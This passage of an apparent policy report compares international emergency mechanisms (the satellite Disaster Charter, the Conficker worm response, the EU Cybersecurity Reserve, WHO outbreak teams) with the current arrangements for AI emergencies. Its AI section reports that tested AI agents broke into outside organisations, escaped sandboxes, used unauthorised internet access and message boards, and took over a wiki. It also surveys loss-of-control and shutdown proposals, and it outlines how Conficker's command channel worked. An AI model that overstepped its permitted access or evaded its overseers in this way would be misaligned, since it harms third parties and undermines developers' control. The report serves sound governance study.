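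The gaps are still hard to justify on grounds of severity. Among the ten deadliest disasters of 2024, the only two without an activation were floods that killed 395 people in Niger and 368 in Pakistan. Both countries already had Authorized Users (Pakistan since 2014, Niger since 2022) who could have requested an activation but did not. Their authorities may have had images from elsewhere or expected little from the service.

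Europe's low use of the Charter is easier to explain, because the European Union has its own mapping service, the Copernicus Emergency Management Service. That service responded to 89 emergencies in 2024. The Charter counted only six activations in Europe that year. Since a 2018 agreement, the two services have shared data and tried to avoid mapping the same disaster twice.

It is harder to establish whether responders use the maps. The Charter asks for feedback after each activation, and users in 2024 reported these purposes:

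- planning, 32 per cent
- communication, 30 per cent
- documentation, 24 per cent
- training and lessons for the future, 12 per cent
- no use, 2 per cent

Everyone who rated the service said it met or exceeded their expectations, and 44 per cent said it greatly exceeded them.

Results this good call for some caution, because users are rating a free service for the agencies that provide it, and people who got nothing useful have little reason to fill in a questionnaire. Project Managers often submit their reports late because they are waiting for users to return the questionnaire. The answers also do not distinguish a map for a press briefing from one that guides a rescue boat, so they do not show how often a map changed what rescuers did.

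During one wildfire, the mapping team tried to produce at least one map a day for the first weeks and sent the maps by WhatsApp to three groups of firefighters. After a flood, specialists overlaid the flooded area on building outlines and identified houses where the water had reached the roof. Rafael Pereira Machado, of Brazil's national disaster centre, said his agency used the Charter to plan searches for flood survivors.

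Other users described its limits. During one flood, cloud blocked the optical satellites and the river's narrow floodplain made radar less useful, although the specialists still produced seven maps. Several users wanted files they could load into their own mapping software instead of finished pictures. According to the annual report, Project Managers sometimes do not realise that the satellites have stopped collecting images, so they do not ask for more.

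The promise of best efforts is a serious weakness in theory, because a country in trouble cannot insist on a single image, but members have been reliable in practice. During the French term from October 2025 to April 2026, each of the 38 activations produced at least one map, and together they produced 753 maps and related products, an average of about 20 each. Having many satellites helps, because if one agency sends nothing, another can often fill the gap. The same promise would be much less reassuring for a task that required every member to act.

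Slow delivery is the better-founded criticism. A map that arrives on the fourth day will usually be too late for people trapped under rubble, though it can still help officials find cut-off villages, choose roads for aid lorries or estimate the cost of rebuilding. The Charter's members have asked how they could deliver the first useful maps sooner. In 2025 ESA ran a contest for AI models that detect earthquake damage in satellite images, with 143 participants from 40 countries. Such a model could shorten the hours of analysis, but the user would still have to call promptly and a satellite would have to pass overhead.

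The Charter has nevertheless changed what a poor country can expect after a disaster. Before 2000, a government without satellites had to find an agency willing to help and arrange terms with it. Now its disaster authority can call one number at any hour and receive free pictures from American, Chinese, European and Indian satellites. Requests grew from 51 activations in 2022 to 85 in 2024, which suggests that disaster authorities find the maps useful. The International Astronautical Federation also chose the Charter for its 2026 World Space Award (IAF, 2026), though an award from the space industry is weak evidence that the maps save lives.

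## Joint action against outbreaks and computer worms

Diseases and computer worms copy themselves, unlike oil shortages and earthquakes, so a delay in one country adds to the work of all the others. In early 2009 companies, researchers and internet administrators worked together against Conficker, a worm that had infected millions of Windows computers. They had no treaty, budget or headquarters. The European Union has since created a standing reserve of private cybersecurity firms. For disease outbreaks, the World Health Organization (WHO) has coordinated a standing network since 2000.

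### How Conficker received its orders

On 23 October 2008, Microsoft released a patch for the flaw that the Conficker worm would exploit four weeks later. Many computer owners had not installed it when the worm appeared. One monitoring system recorded about 3,000 infection attempts an hour during most of 20 November and 115,000 an hour by the next morning. These figures come from *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a lessons-learned report that the Rendon Group, a contractor, wrote for the US Department of Homeland Security after interviewing 15 of the working group's members.

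The worm linked infected computers into a botnet, a collection of machines that one person can command from a distance. Earlier botnets took their orders from a few fixed web addresses, which defenders learned to block. Conficker's author, whom nobody had publicly identified by the time of the report, used a moving target:

1. Each day, every infected computer ran a formula that produced the same list of 250 web addresses.
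2. The author could run the formula too, register one address from the list and put new instructions there.
3. The infected computers tried the addresses and downloaded what they found, but only if it carried the author's digital signature.

Researchers soon worked out the formula, so they could calculate future lists. If they registered or blocked every address first, the author would have nowhere to leave instructions. The signature prevented them from using the addresses to send a clean-up command, but they could point the addresses at their own servers and count the infected machines that connected.

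### From one small company to 110 registries

Every web address ends in a top-level domain, such as .com or .fr, and a registry decides who gets the addresses under each one. In January 2009 a small company, Support Intelligence, was registering 500 Conficker addresses a day at its own expense. On 28 January it asked for financial relief from ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's address system (Piscitello, 2010, *Conficker Summary and Review*). Others had reason to take the request seriously, because a few months earlier the security firm FireEye had used the same method against another botnet, Srizbi. FireEye could not afford to continue after about two weeks, and the criminals regained control.

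ICANN waived its fees, which it had never been asked to do. On 3 February its managers met registries, researchers, Microsoft and the FBI in Atlanta, where many of them were already attending a conference. Three companies ran the five top-level domains that the first version of the worm used, so a few people could commit most of the resources needed. The second version had added China's .cn, and the Chinese authorities agreed to block the worm's .cn addresses soon after a national holiday. When Microsoft announced the group on 12 February, the group had already registered every Conficker address for the next ten days.

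The author then made the task much larger.

| Version | First detected | Addresses a day | Top-level domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | November 2008 | 250 | 5 |
| B | December 2008 | 250 | 8 |
| C | February–March 2009 | 50,000, from 1 April | About 110 |

Most of the new domains belonged to countries. A member of the group wrote in SecurityWeek that there were 103 of these country domains, and that their registries generally had no formal relationship with ICANN. The group had less than three weeks to organise the registries. ICANN sent each registry a list of the addresses it needed to block and an explanation of the threat, but some of ICANN's contact details were wrong or led to people without authority to act. One registry accused ICANN of threatening it.

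Most registries cooperated, and the group blocked all the addresses on 1 April, according to the Rendon Group. By November the group had more than 300 member organisations and was sending the registries new lists every month, covering the next several months. Software checked that each address was blocked before the day the worm would use it, according to Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009).

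Blocking could also harm people unconnected to the worm, because the worm's formula sometimes produced an address that somebody already owned. One belonged to Southwest Airlines, whose website faced heavy traffic from infected computers on 13 March until the airline redirected the address. No regulator oversaw the blocking decisions, and the group occasionally shut down a legitimate site by mistake, though it seems to have restored these sites quickly.

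### What a single gap could undo

In the first two versions, all the infected computers used the same list of 250 addresses, so the worm's author could reach them through any one the group missed. In March 2009, the group left two or three addresses open through human error (the Rendon report gives both numbers). The author upgraded nearly a million machines to version C that spring, partly through these gaps.

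A single open address mattered less with version C, because each computer tried only 500 of the day's 50,000 addresses. One such address would reach about 1 per cent of the computers. If the worm's author controlled *k* addresses and each computer chose its 500 at random, the share reached in a day would be roughly 1 − (1 − *k*/50,000)⁵⁰⁰.

| Addresses the author controls | Infected computers reached in a day |
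|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 455 (one registry's average share) | 99% |

The last row assumes that the formula spread addresses evenly over 110 domains. If so, one registry that refused to block any addresses could have given the worm's author access to almost the whole version C botnet, even if the other 109 blocked all of theirs. The author would have had to register several hundred addresses for a single day, which would have been expensive and conspicuous but possible.

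Some registries refused to act without a court order. Piscitello warns that even a one-day delay could weaken the response, because the worm used a new list every day. Advance lists reduced this problem, since a registry with several months' notice had time to go to court. They could not help if a registry refused to act at all or if national law prohibited the blocking.

Version C also let infected computers pass updates directly to each other, without using any web address. About a week after 1 April, the worm's author used this route to install a program that sent spam and another that tried to sell fake antivirus software. The group had blocked the addresses, but the author could still reach the computers that had version C. Some members suspected that the 50,000 addresses were mainly a distraction.

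Members also worried that the worm's author was reading their main mailing list, which had at least 300 people on it by late March. Each new version of the worm responded to something the defenders had done. An AI system that could read its opponents' plans would pose the same problem, and those plans would be hard to keep secret in a mechanism that needs hundreds of participants.

### What the group stopped and what it left infected

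All but one of the members the Rendon Group interviewed considered the effort a full or partial success at preventing a major attack. But they were judging their own work, and the worm author's intentions remain unknown. Publicity may have scared the author off, or the author may never have planned anything worse than renting out the machines. The best evidence that the group succeeded is that computers infected with the worm's first two versions, by far the larger part of the botnet, apparently received no new orders after the March mistakes.

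The group did much less for the infected computers themselves. The Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that tracks malicious software, estimated that about seven million still had the worm in October 2009. Interviewees described the clean-up with phrases such as "absolute failure". The group could offer removal tools but could not make anyone use them, and many owners ran pirated copies of Windows that they rarely updated.

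A joint action that only contains a threat needs every participant to keep it going. Because the machines stayed infected, the blocking had to continue indefinitely, and in the spring registries began asking how long they would have to do it. Nearly all the country registries agreed to continue until the end of 2009, but some later said they would stop blocking version C, citing the cost and doubts about their legal position.

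Much of the strain came from improvisation. Volunteers checked the lists at night and on weekends, and nobody had the authority to assign tasks. One member described the US government's role as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge", although it had funded some of the research that cracked the worm's code. Staff from the national computer emergency team joined the mailing list only in mid-March. One interviewee said the community would have had no chance of handling two such worms at once, but another thought it would have found a way.

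The interviewees asked for shared communication tools and a paid staff of no more than five. None wanted a standing organisation to manage every threat, because each threat needs different people. Piscitello argues for more formal arrangements alongside the volunteers, and ICANN created a fast procedure for waiving its contract terms in an emergency. The two positions are compatible. The group could not have known in advance which researchers it would need, but it could have had correct telephone numbers for the registries, and governments could have settled whether a registry needed a court order.

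### The EU's reserve of private responders

The EU has prepared more of this in advance. The European Union's *Cyber Solidarity Act* (2025) created the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, through which private firms help the victims of serious cyber incidents. It is a standing mechanism with paid responders, but a victim cannot call them directly. The Act names three kinds of user:

- the cyber crisis authorities and computer security incident response teams of EU countries
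- CERT-EU, the team that serves the EU's own institutions
- the equivalent authorities of countries outside the EU that have joined its Digital Europe funding programme on terms that include the Reserve

If hackers shut down a Portuguese hospital, for example, a Portuguese authority would have to request help from the Reserve. It would describe the incident, its likely effects on other countries, the help it needed and what Portugal had already done. Users must take their own measures first because the Reserve supplements national efforts.

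ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs the Reserve and assesses requests from EU countries and institutions. It must reply within 48 hours, but that deadline doesn't cover the arrival of help, for which providers need only be able to act "within a short timeframe". When several requests compete, ENISA considers the severity of each incident, the importance of the organisation affected and the risk of spread to other countries. If requests are otherwise equal, EU countries come first.

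Countries outside the EU face a longer procedure. The European Commission checks each year whether they have prepared adequately and whether helping them fits EU policy. The Council, where member governments sit, must then authorise support for up to a year at a time. Ukraine's authorisation took about four weeks from the draft decision of 18 May 2026. That would be a long wait during an attack, but until the authorisation expires, Ukraine can ask for help without another political decision.

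#### Contracts before the emergency

The Reserve had 47 private providers in June 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *EU Security Experts to Support Ukrainian Orgs in Case of Cyber-Attacks*). To qualify, a firm must show that it has done similar work, can protect confidential information and has staff with security clearance where a country requires it. It must also work in the languages users need. ENISA checks who controls each firm. The Act normally excludes companies controlled from outside the EU and other eligible countries, but it allows exceptions if the Reserve would otherwise lack essential expertise.

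The user and the provider still sign an agreement for each deployment, based on an ENISA template that covers liability. The Commission, ENISA and the users bear no contractual liability for damage the services cause to third parties. The EU avoids some of the trouble governments have had over such claims in nuclear assistance, because it buys a commercial service and firms are used to negotiating and insuring their liability.

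A reserve that nobody calls on can waste money, so the Act requires providers to offer to convert unused response time into related preparation, such as training or exercises. This gives providers a reason to stay in contact with the organisations they may have to help. The Act also lets the EU carry unspent Reserve money into the following year.

The Reserve's budget is small. The Commission agreed to contribute €36 million, according to the European Commission's *ENISA to operate the EU Cybersecurity Reserve* (2025), and ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve* places that sum in a work programme for 2025 to 2027. Divided evenly, this is less than €450,000 per member state a year. That could pay for specialists in a few serious incidents, but it would cover little of the help needed if a worm struck hospitals and power companies in twenty countries at once. The firms supplying the specialists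 would also be getting calls from their ordinary customers.

#### Little public evidence of use

ENISA signed its agreement with the Commission in August 2025, and the Reserve was due to be fully operational by the end of that year, according to Digital Watch's *ENISA takes charge of new EU Cybersecurity Reserve operations*. It is hard to tell how often anyone has used it. In May 2026 ENISA declined to disclose the services or the users, according to Pisonero Hernández in *European Commission calls on EU Council to authorise support for Ukraine*. The same article describes Moldova as the only country outside the EU to have benefited so far, which could mean that it received help or only that it gained access to the Reserve.

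Ukraine became the second such country in June, when the Council approved its inclusion, according to the European Commission's *EU provides cyber support to Ukraine against major attacks* (2026). Natalia Tkachuk, a Ukrainian security official, said in The Record's *EU grants Ukraine access to cybersecurity reserve for major attacks* that Ukraine hopes its firms will eventually join as providers. These firms have more experience of Russian attacks than most, so the EU would benefit too.

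Secrecy protects victims, who may not want attackers or customers to know how badly they were hit, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the Reserve works. The Commission must publish some of the missing evidence in an evaluation due by 5 February 2027. The evaluation has to cover the average time taken to answer requests and to deploy help, and the share of services converted to preparation.

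Even if the Reserve acted quickly, it would do a different job from the Conficker group. The Reserve's firms repair the systems of organisations that ask for help. They have no power to make a registry block an address or to disconnect infected machines whose owners do nothing.

### How the WHO's outbreak network sends teams

The Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN), which the WHO set up in 2000, is a network of institutions rather than states. Its members include public health institutes, laboratories, universities and aid organisations. A request usually becomes a deployed team in this way:

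1. A health ministry asks for help, normally through the WHO's office in the country, or accepts an offer of help from the WHO.
2. WHO staff assess the risk and agree with the ministry which skills are missing.
3. The network's support team at the WHO asks the members for people with those skills.
4. Members offer candidates, and the WHO selects them and arranges their travel.
5. The experts work under the WHO's coordination in support of the ministry, typically for several weeks.

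A member institution usually keeps paying its expert's salary while the WHO covers travel and living costs. A member may decline any request, as may a team registered for nuclear assistance. By 2013 the network had taken part in 137 missions to 79 countries, territories and areas, according to a history by John Mackenzie and colleagues. The Ebola epidemic in West Africa then led to the network's largest deployment up to that time.

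Some of the work can happen far from the outbreak. When a new lung disease, SARS, spread through Asia and to Canada in 2003, the WHO linked 11 laboratories in nine countries, which compared results daily. Within a month they had identified a new coronavirus as the cause. This was a best-effort task, because one correct answer served everybody.

### The delay over Ebola in 2014

Ebola had been spreading in Guinea since about December 2013, but health workers did not recognise it until March 2014. The first foreign experts, including teams from the network, arrived within about two weeks. By the end of May the disease had reached Liberia and Sierra Leone. On 21 June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières described the epidemic as out of control.

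The WHO did not declare an international health emergency until 8 August, when the affected countries had reported about 1,700 cases and more than 900 deaths. The network did not need the declaration to send experts and had been sending them for months. But the declaration was the WHO's strongest way to alert other governments, and most of the big foreign contributions of money, treatment centres and troops came after it. The epidemic eventually reached more than 28,600 reported cases and 11,300 deaths.

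An independent panel led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam GB, concluded in 2015 that the delay in declaring the emergency was significant and unjustifiable. It also found that the WHO lacked the capacity and the culture to run a full emergency response. The WHO then created an emergency fund that it could spend immediately and a single programme for health emergencies.

An earlier declaration would probably have saved lives, although nobody can say how many. It would not have fixed the other weakness, the small scale of the response. The network could lend epidemiologists and laboratory specialists, but the epidemic also required thousands of treatment beds, safe burial teams and people to trace contacts. The network was first activated fairly quickly, but the WHO had no reliable way to expand a small response when it failed.

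As with nuclear assistance, no team can enter a country that refuses it. But under the International Health Regulations, the treaty on disease outbreaks, the WHO can share what it knows with other governments if a country rejects its offer to collaborate and the danger is serious enough.

### A share of vaccines and drugs for the WHO

Experts need vaccines, drugs and tests to respond to an outbreak, but rich countries bought these up early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025, tries to secure a share for the WHO in advance. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would aim to give the WHO rapid access to 20 per cent of its production of vaccines, treatments and tests for the disease, as it makes them. At least 10 per cent of production would be donated, and the rest of the WHO's share would be sold at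 affordable prices. The WHO would distribute the products according to health risk and need.

For a company making 50 million doses a month, the target would be 10 million doses, at least 5 million of them free. Because the pledge grows with production, it doesn't require anyone to stockpile vaccine before a disease emerges, but it also supplies no doses until a factory starts making the vaccine.

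Companies would take on this duty by signing individual contracts with the WHO, and in return the system is meant to give them access to samples and genetic data of dangerous microbes. The WHO has had a similar arrangement for pandemic influenza since 2011, but its contracts have not yet been used in an influenza pandemic.

Adopting the agreement did not bring this part into force. The Assembly left the detailed rules to an annex, which negotiators were to submit in May 2026 at the earliest. Governments cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, and 60 must then ratify the agreement. Manufacturers would still have to sign their contracts. The set-aside is therefore very unlikely to bind any company before 2027. The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, left the WHO in January 2026, so the plan may also depend on companies whose government is not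 part of it.

### Speed, private operators and holdouts

| | Conficker Working Group | EU Cybersecurity Reserve | Outbreak network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 15 days from the request to ICANN to ten days of blocked addresses | Reply within 48 hours; deployment times not public | Experts within about two weeks of detection in 2014; large-scale help after months |
| Private operators | Led the response and controlled the addresses | Supply the responders under contract | Some provide experts; drug makers would supply products |
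| Effect of one refusal | Could reopen the botnet to its author | Other providers may fill the gap | A country that refuses teams can keep the outbreak going |

The 15-day figure makes the Conficker group look faster than it was, because the worm had been spreading for more than two months before the request. Those fighting Conficker lost time finding money and contacts, while in 2014 the experts were available but the WHO was slow to call for more. A deadline like ENISA's would not have prevented either delay, because it starts only when somebody makes a request.

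Private operators mattered most where they controlled the systems that had to change. A registry could block an address in minutes, but a team of visiting experts could not. The EU can replace one security firm with another, but Conficker's defenders could not replace a particular country's registry. A mechanism against self-copying software would therefore need agreements with the operators of specific networks and data centres, as well as a pool of skilled responders.

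Epidemics and computer worms are both weakest-link problems, but they differ in who is harmed when someone refuses to cooperate. A country that refuses outbreak teams usually suffers first, which gives its government a reason to reconsider. A registry that declined to block Conficker's addresses saved itself work, and most of the infected computers that could then receive orders were in other countries. Persuasion was enough for most registries in 2009, when complying took little effort and nobody had a political reason to refuse.

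## What exists for AI emergencies now

As of December 2026, no standing mechanism commits governments to act together against an AI emergency. A government facing such an emergency could expect some notification and could consult several groups of experts, but it would have to arrange almost all joint action during the emergency itself. Even notification has been slow. In 2026 four companies confirmed that their models had entered real outside systems during tests, and the dates that two of them published show where the delays occurred.

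### How news of the 2026 incidents travelled

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut it down and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI investigated after a security alert on 19 July and traced the intrusion to its agents the next day.

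In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and noticed forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know that the message board existed. No international alert system could have helped at that stage, because the warning had not yet reached the right people within OpenAI.

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. It reviewed about 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The two organisations it was initially able to reach had noticed nothing. The review missed some records, and in August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January. It then searched 481 million records and found no others as serious.

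| Incident | Began | Developer found it | Developer told those affected | Developer told the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | About 10 July | 20 July | 21 July | 21 July |
| Three Anthropic cases | April, for the earliest | 24 July | 27 July, except one it could not yet reach | 30 July |
| Fourth Anthropic case | January | August | By September | September |

In the first four cases, the companies began telling the victims within three days of discovering the incidents. Discovery took ten days at Hugging Face, about three months for the earliest of Anthropic's first three cases and about seven months for the fourth. A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would have saved little of that time, much less than better monitoring inside the companies.

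The Claude models did not copy themselves elsewhere, which limited the harm from the delay. A delay of even three days would be far too long against a system that spreads within hours, as in the trial by Air and colleagues.

A company can also know about a problem without disclosing it. In the spring, OpenAI agents spent two months exchanging messages on a dormant German-language wiki. Outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts and published a report on 4 September, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day and promised a framework for disclosing such behaviour. Its leaders had already known about the incident for weeks, according to Reuters reporting cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

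Other developers confirmed their cases later. Meta confirmed its case on 5 August, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), and told Fortune (2026) that it was still investigating. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, according to a news report on Simon Willison's weblog (2026). Irregular, an outside testing firm, was involved in the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases. A fault at a shared supplier gives all its customers reason to check at once. The companies may have warned each other privately, but the public confirmations took about two months.

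A developer's silence is therefore weak evidence that nothing has happened. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* made this point in July about several companies, including Google and Meta, which had both confirmed incidents by the end of September.

### Arrangements a government could turn to

| Arrangement | Type | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU incident reports | Notification | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
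| California incident reports | Notification | In force since January 2026 |
| US–China incident channel | Notification | Planned |
| Paris Declaration | Notification and consultation | Political commitment by nine governments and nine companies |
| Network of national AI institutes | Consultation | Active, mainly on testing methods |
| UN panel, dialogue and Security Council | Consultation | Active, with no responders of their own |
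| Agreements with outside evaluators | Consultation | In use for investigations |
| EU Cybersecurity Reserve | Joint action | Active, but only repairs victims' systems |

### What the reporting rules miss

The EU's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. The Commission has said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This should make companies a little less reluctant to file.

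A code of practice that OpenAI has signed adds deadlines of five days for reporting cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for reporting serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission confirmed that it had received OpenAI's report on the wiki but would not say when. Nobody has shown that the agents did measurable harm there, so it is unclear which deadline applied, if any.

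California gives the largest developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. New York and Illinois have also passed laws that include incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Neither the EU nor the California rules fitted the Hugging Face breach well. According to KQED, the California law did not require a report, because it mainly covers incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. The EU duty starts when a company puts a model on the market, but OpenAI never released the internal model chiefly responsible for the breach. A spokesperson said OpenAI had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities anyway.

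*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the problem to rules that apply only after harm occurs. It found only one trigger in the two laws that clearly doesn't require harm, California's rule on models that deceive their developers to get around controls. If someone steals a model's weights, the developer may detect the theft but never learn what the thief did with them. Under disease-reporting rules, by contrast, governments must notify the WHO of even a single case of smallpox.

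The reports also go mainly to domestic authorities. An EU report can reach regulators in several member countries, but neither law requires anyone to warn a government in Asia or Africa.

### Warnings between governments

On 20 September the United States proposed an AI incident alert system to China, keeping chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). A summit between the two presidents that month ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). On 10 November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries planned to set up the alert channel. Public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

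Even a warning alone could be valuable between rivals. A government that finds a foreign AI system in its networks may mistake an accident for an attack, and a prompt message from the other country would give it a reason to wait before responding. But the channel as described would not commit either country to do anything about the system.

Nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) on 9 November. They support rapid alert systems, a common way of classifying incidents, and timely sharing of information about serious cyber incidents and failures of control. Beyond that, they agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The signatories include France, Japan, the United Kingdom, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta.

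### Where a government could get advice

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links government institutes that study AI, including those of the United States and the United Kingdom. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The new name describes its work better, because members mainly compare ways of testing models. Their staff would be useful in an emergency, but membership does not oblige an institute to send anyone.

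The institutes' tests can also cause incidents. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests.

In 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI, which assesses evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which gives governments a place to talk. The Security Council, which met to discuss AI on 23 September 2026, could in theory order states to act, but the United States and China are among the five members that could veto such an order.

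China revised its national emergency plan in 2025 and included AI safety among the risks to prepare for. This may help Chinese officials respond, but a domestic plan gives other countries no right to a warning or assistance.

Outside evaluators have examined the 2026 incidents most closely. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the behaviour of OpenAI's models and published their own report. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR, initially for eight weeks, that gave the evaluator wide access to records and allowed employees to share confidential information. A government would need this kind of access in an emergency, but companies now choose whom to admit and on what terms. An investigation that takes weeks is also of little use while a system is spreading.

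### Little to call on for joint action

The EU Cybersecurity Reserve could repair victims' networks but could not shut down the AI system attacking them. Shutting it down would fall first to the system's developer. The companies that signed the Paris Declaration promised to build mechanisms to shut down model operations "within their control", including during training and internal use. This promise would have been relevant to the 2026 incidents, in which the models were still running for their developers or testers, but it would not cover a copy on hardware outside the companies' control.

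In November a report for California's governor recommended that companies prepare verified shutdown procedures and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report also calls for wider incident reporting. If the recommendations become law, California, where several leading developers are based, could order emergency shutdowns alongside other governments.

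### What the published proposals would pool

Most proposals would pool information and expertise. Somani and colleagues want governments and developers to agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it, and to share more information, including on how computing power is used. Developers would write clear escalation procedures and practise them regularly. The report recommends closer international coordination but leaves developers to prepare containment measures. That is sensible only while developers still control the hardware.

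Gruetzemacher plans for the later stage, when a system is already outside anyone's control. The framework targets the data centres, networks, power, factories and robots that such a system needs to keep operating at a global scale. Its responses fall into three classes. The mildest include isolating particular machines, the next include shutting down parts of a network, and the most severe include cutting power and other critical infrastructure, despite the enormous harm this would do.

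Gruetzemacher thinks automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt trading on stock exchanges, could be introduced now with little political difficulty. Gruetzemacher's framework also calls for stronger food, medicine and power supplies, because leaders will hesitate to order a shutdown that could starve people. It describes international coordination as essential but does not cover geopolitics, detection or verification. Those are the hardest parts of an international mechanism, so the framework is more useful as a list of measures for members to prepare than as a plan for getting them to act together.

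The scheme by Gomez and colleagues addresses an earlier step, deciding whether an incident needs an international response at all. It applies eight criteria in order:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Is the incident in an excluded field, such as military use?
3. Does it involve help with weapons of mass destruction, stolen model weights or loss of control by the developer? If so, it escalates immediately, even without confirmed harm.
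4. Does it share a cause with other recent incidents, so that they should count together?
5. Has it caused recognised harm, and is that harm severe or catastrophic?
6. Does containing it require several countries?
7. Has it done permanent damage that affects other countries?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness elsewhere?

The answers lead to one of three results. "Escalate" means that countries need to coordinate, "alert" means that they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means that no international response is needed. In a test on ten incidents, the scheme rated five "escalate", two "alert" and three "discard". The one loss-of-control incident was rated only "alert".

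The third criterion is the scheme's most useful feature because it can be met before anyone is harmed. It would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach, in which agents acted for days without OpenAI's knowledge, though someone would still have had to notice the breach. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, acknowledge that the necessary data are scattered among companies and governments, and that some influence campaigns left no sign in any developer's systems. Members would therefore need to pool incident data before the scheme could work reliably.

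Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global governance may become feasible only in a crisis, when the harm from doing nothing is too great to ignore. If so, governments should prepare the tools beforehand. The quick agreement on the nuclear treaties after Chernobyl supports this advice, because the drafters had earlier guidelines to build on. But if governments wait for a disaster to adopt these tools, they can't use them to limit the first disaster, which could be the worst.

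Some proposals would have the United Nations coordinate responses to AI emergencies. The UN's advisory body on AI listed this as a function of global governance in its 2023 interim report, but its final report a year later did not recommend a new AI agency. A UN scheme could pool warnings and help from almost every country, including poor ones that a group of AI powers would leave out. Its size would also make it slow, unless members agreed in advance to let a small staff act.

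### A new body, an existing one or an informal network

In September, leaders of more than 30 mostly European countries signed a call for stronger control of the most advanced AI. It proposes exploring a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. A new body could have a clear emergency mandate and its own technical staff from the start, instead of applying rules that governments wrote for other purposes.

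The body would need the countries with the largest developers and data centres to join, but neither the United States nor China signed even the Paris Declaration, which commits governments to much less. If they stayed out, the body could still advise its members and help them clear their own networks, but it could do little about a system running in either country.

Extending an existing organisation would be faster than creating a new one. Some have called for a rapid response network of the national AI institutes, whose staff already test dangerous models and know their counterparts abroad. The Paris signatories also want alert systems to build on existing cybersecurity arrangements, which have contact points and experience with urgent incidents. A few strong institutes could analyse a system on a best-effort basis.

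However, the institutes' network exists to compare measurements, and China was not among its founding members. An institute that finds a way to stop a system may have no legal power to do so, even in its own country. Giving institutes emergency duties might also make developers more cautious about what they show staff who could later recommend a shutdown.

Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, prefers to build expertise from the bottom up, following the example of the internet, where different organisations run different parts and coordinate through common standards, with no single authority over the whole. Komaitis worries that governments will depend on AI companies for the evidence they need to regulate them. The 2026 incidents support this concern, because most of what the public knows about them came from the companies themselves.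 The wiki case also shows the value of independent researchers, who found what the official monitoring had missed.

An informal network could start quickly and include companies, universities and experts from countries whose governments distrust each other, but it could not force anyone to act. Persuasion worked on most registries during the Conficker outbreak, but disconnecting a data centre could cost its owner millions and cut off hospitals or banks. If the owner refused, volunteers would need more than persuasion.

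The institutes, alongside independent researchers, are the most practical place to begin for analysis and shared tools. Every option for shutting down machines depends on powers that governments must first create at home, because a state cannot pledge to disconnect a data centre on its own territory if it has no power to order it.

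## How joint action on an AI emergency could be started

Governments that can order a data centre off the network also need a rule for when to do so together. Existing mechanisms offer four such rules: joint action starts when the affected state asks for help, when a registered user requests it, when the members vote for it, or by default after a technical finding.

### What speaks for each rule

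When the affected state requests help, its consent is clear. Its government chooses whom to admit and cannot later complain of interference. This suits an AI emergency that mostly harms one country, such as an attack on that country's hospitals. Help can also be arranged fairly quickly. On 22 May 2001 Panama told the IAEA that a radiotherapy accident had affected 28 patients, and asked for help under the assistance convention. Experts from France, Japan, the United States and the IAEA were due to leave for Panama four days later. By 2 June the IAEA had sent other governments the team's preliminary conclusions. But a government can only ask once it knows it has an emergency and is willing to say so.

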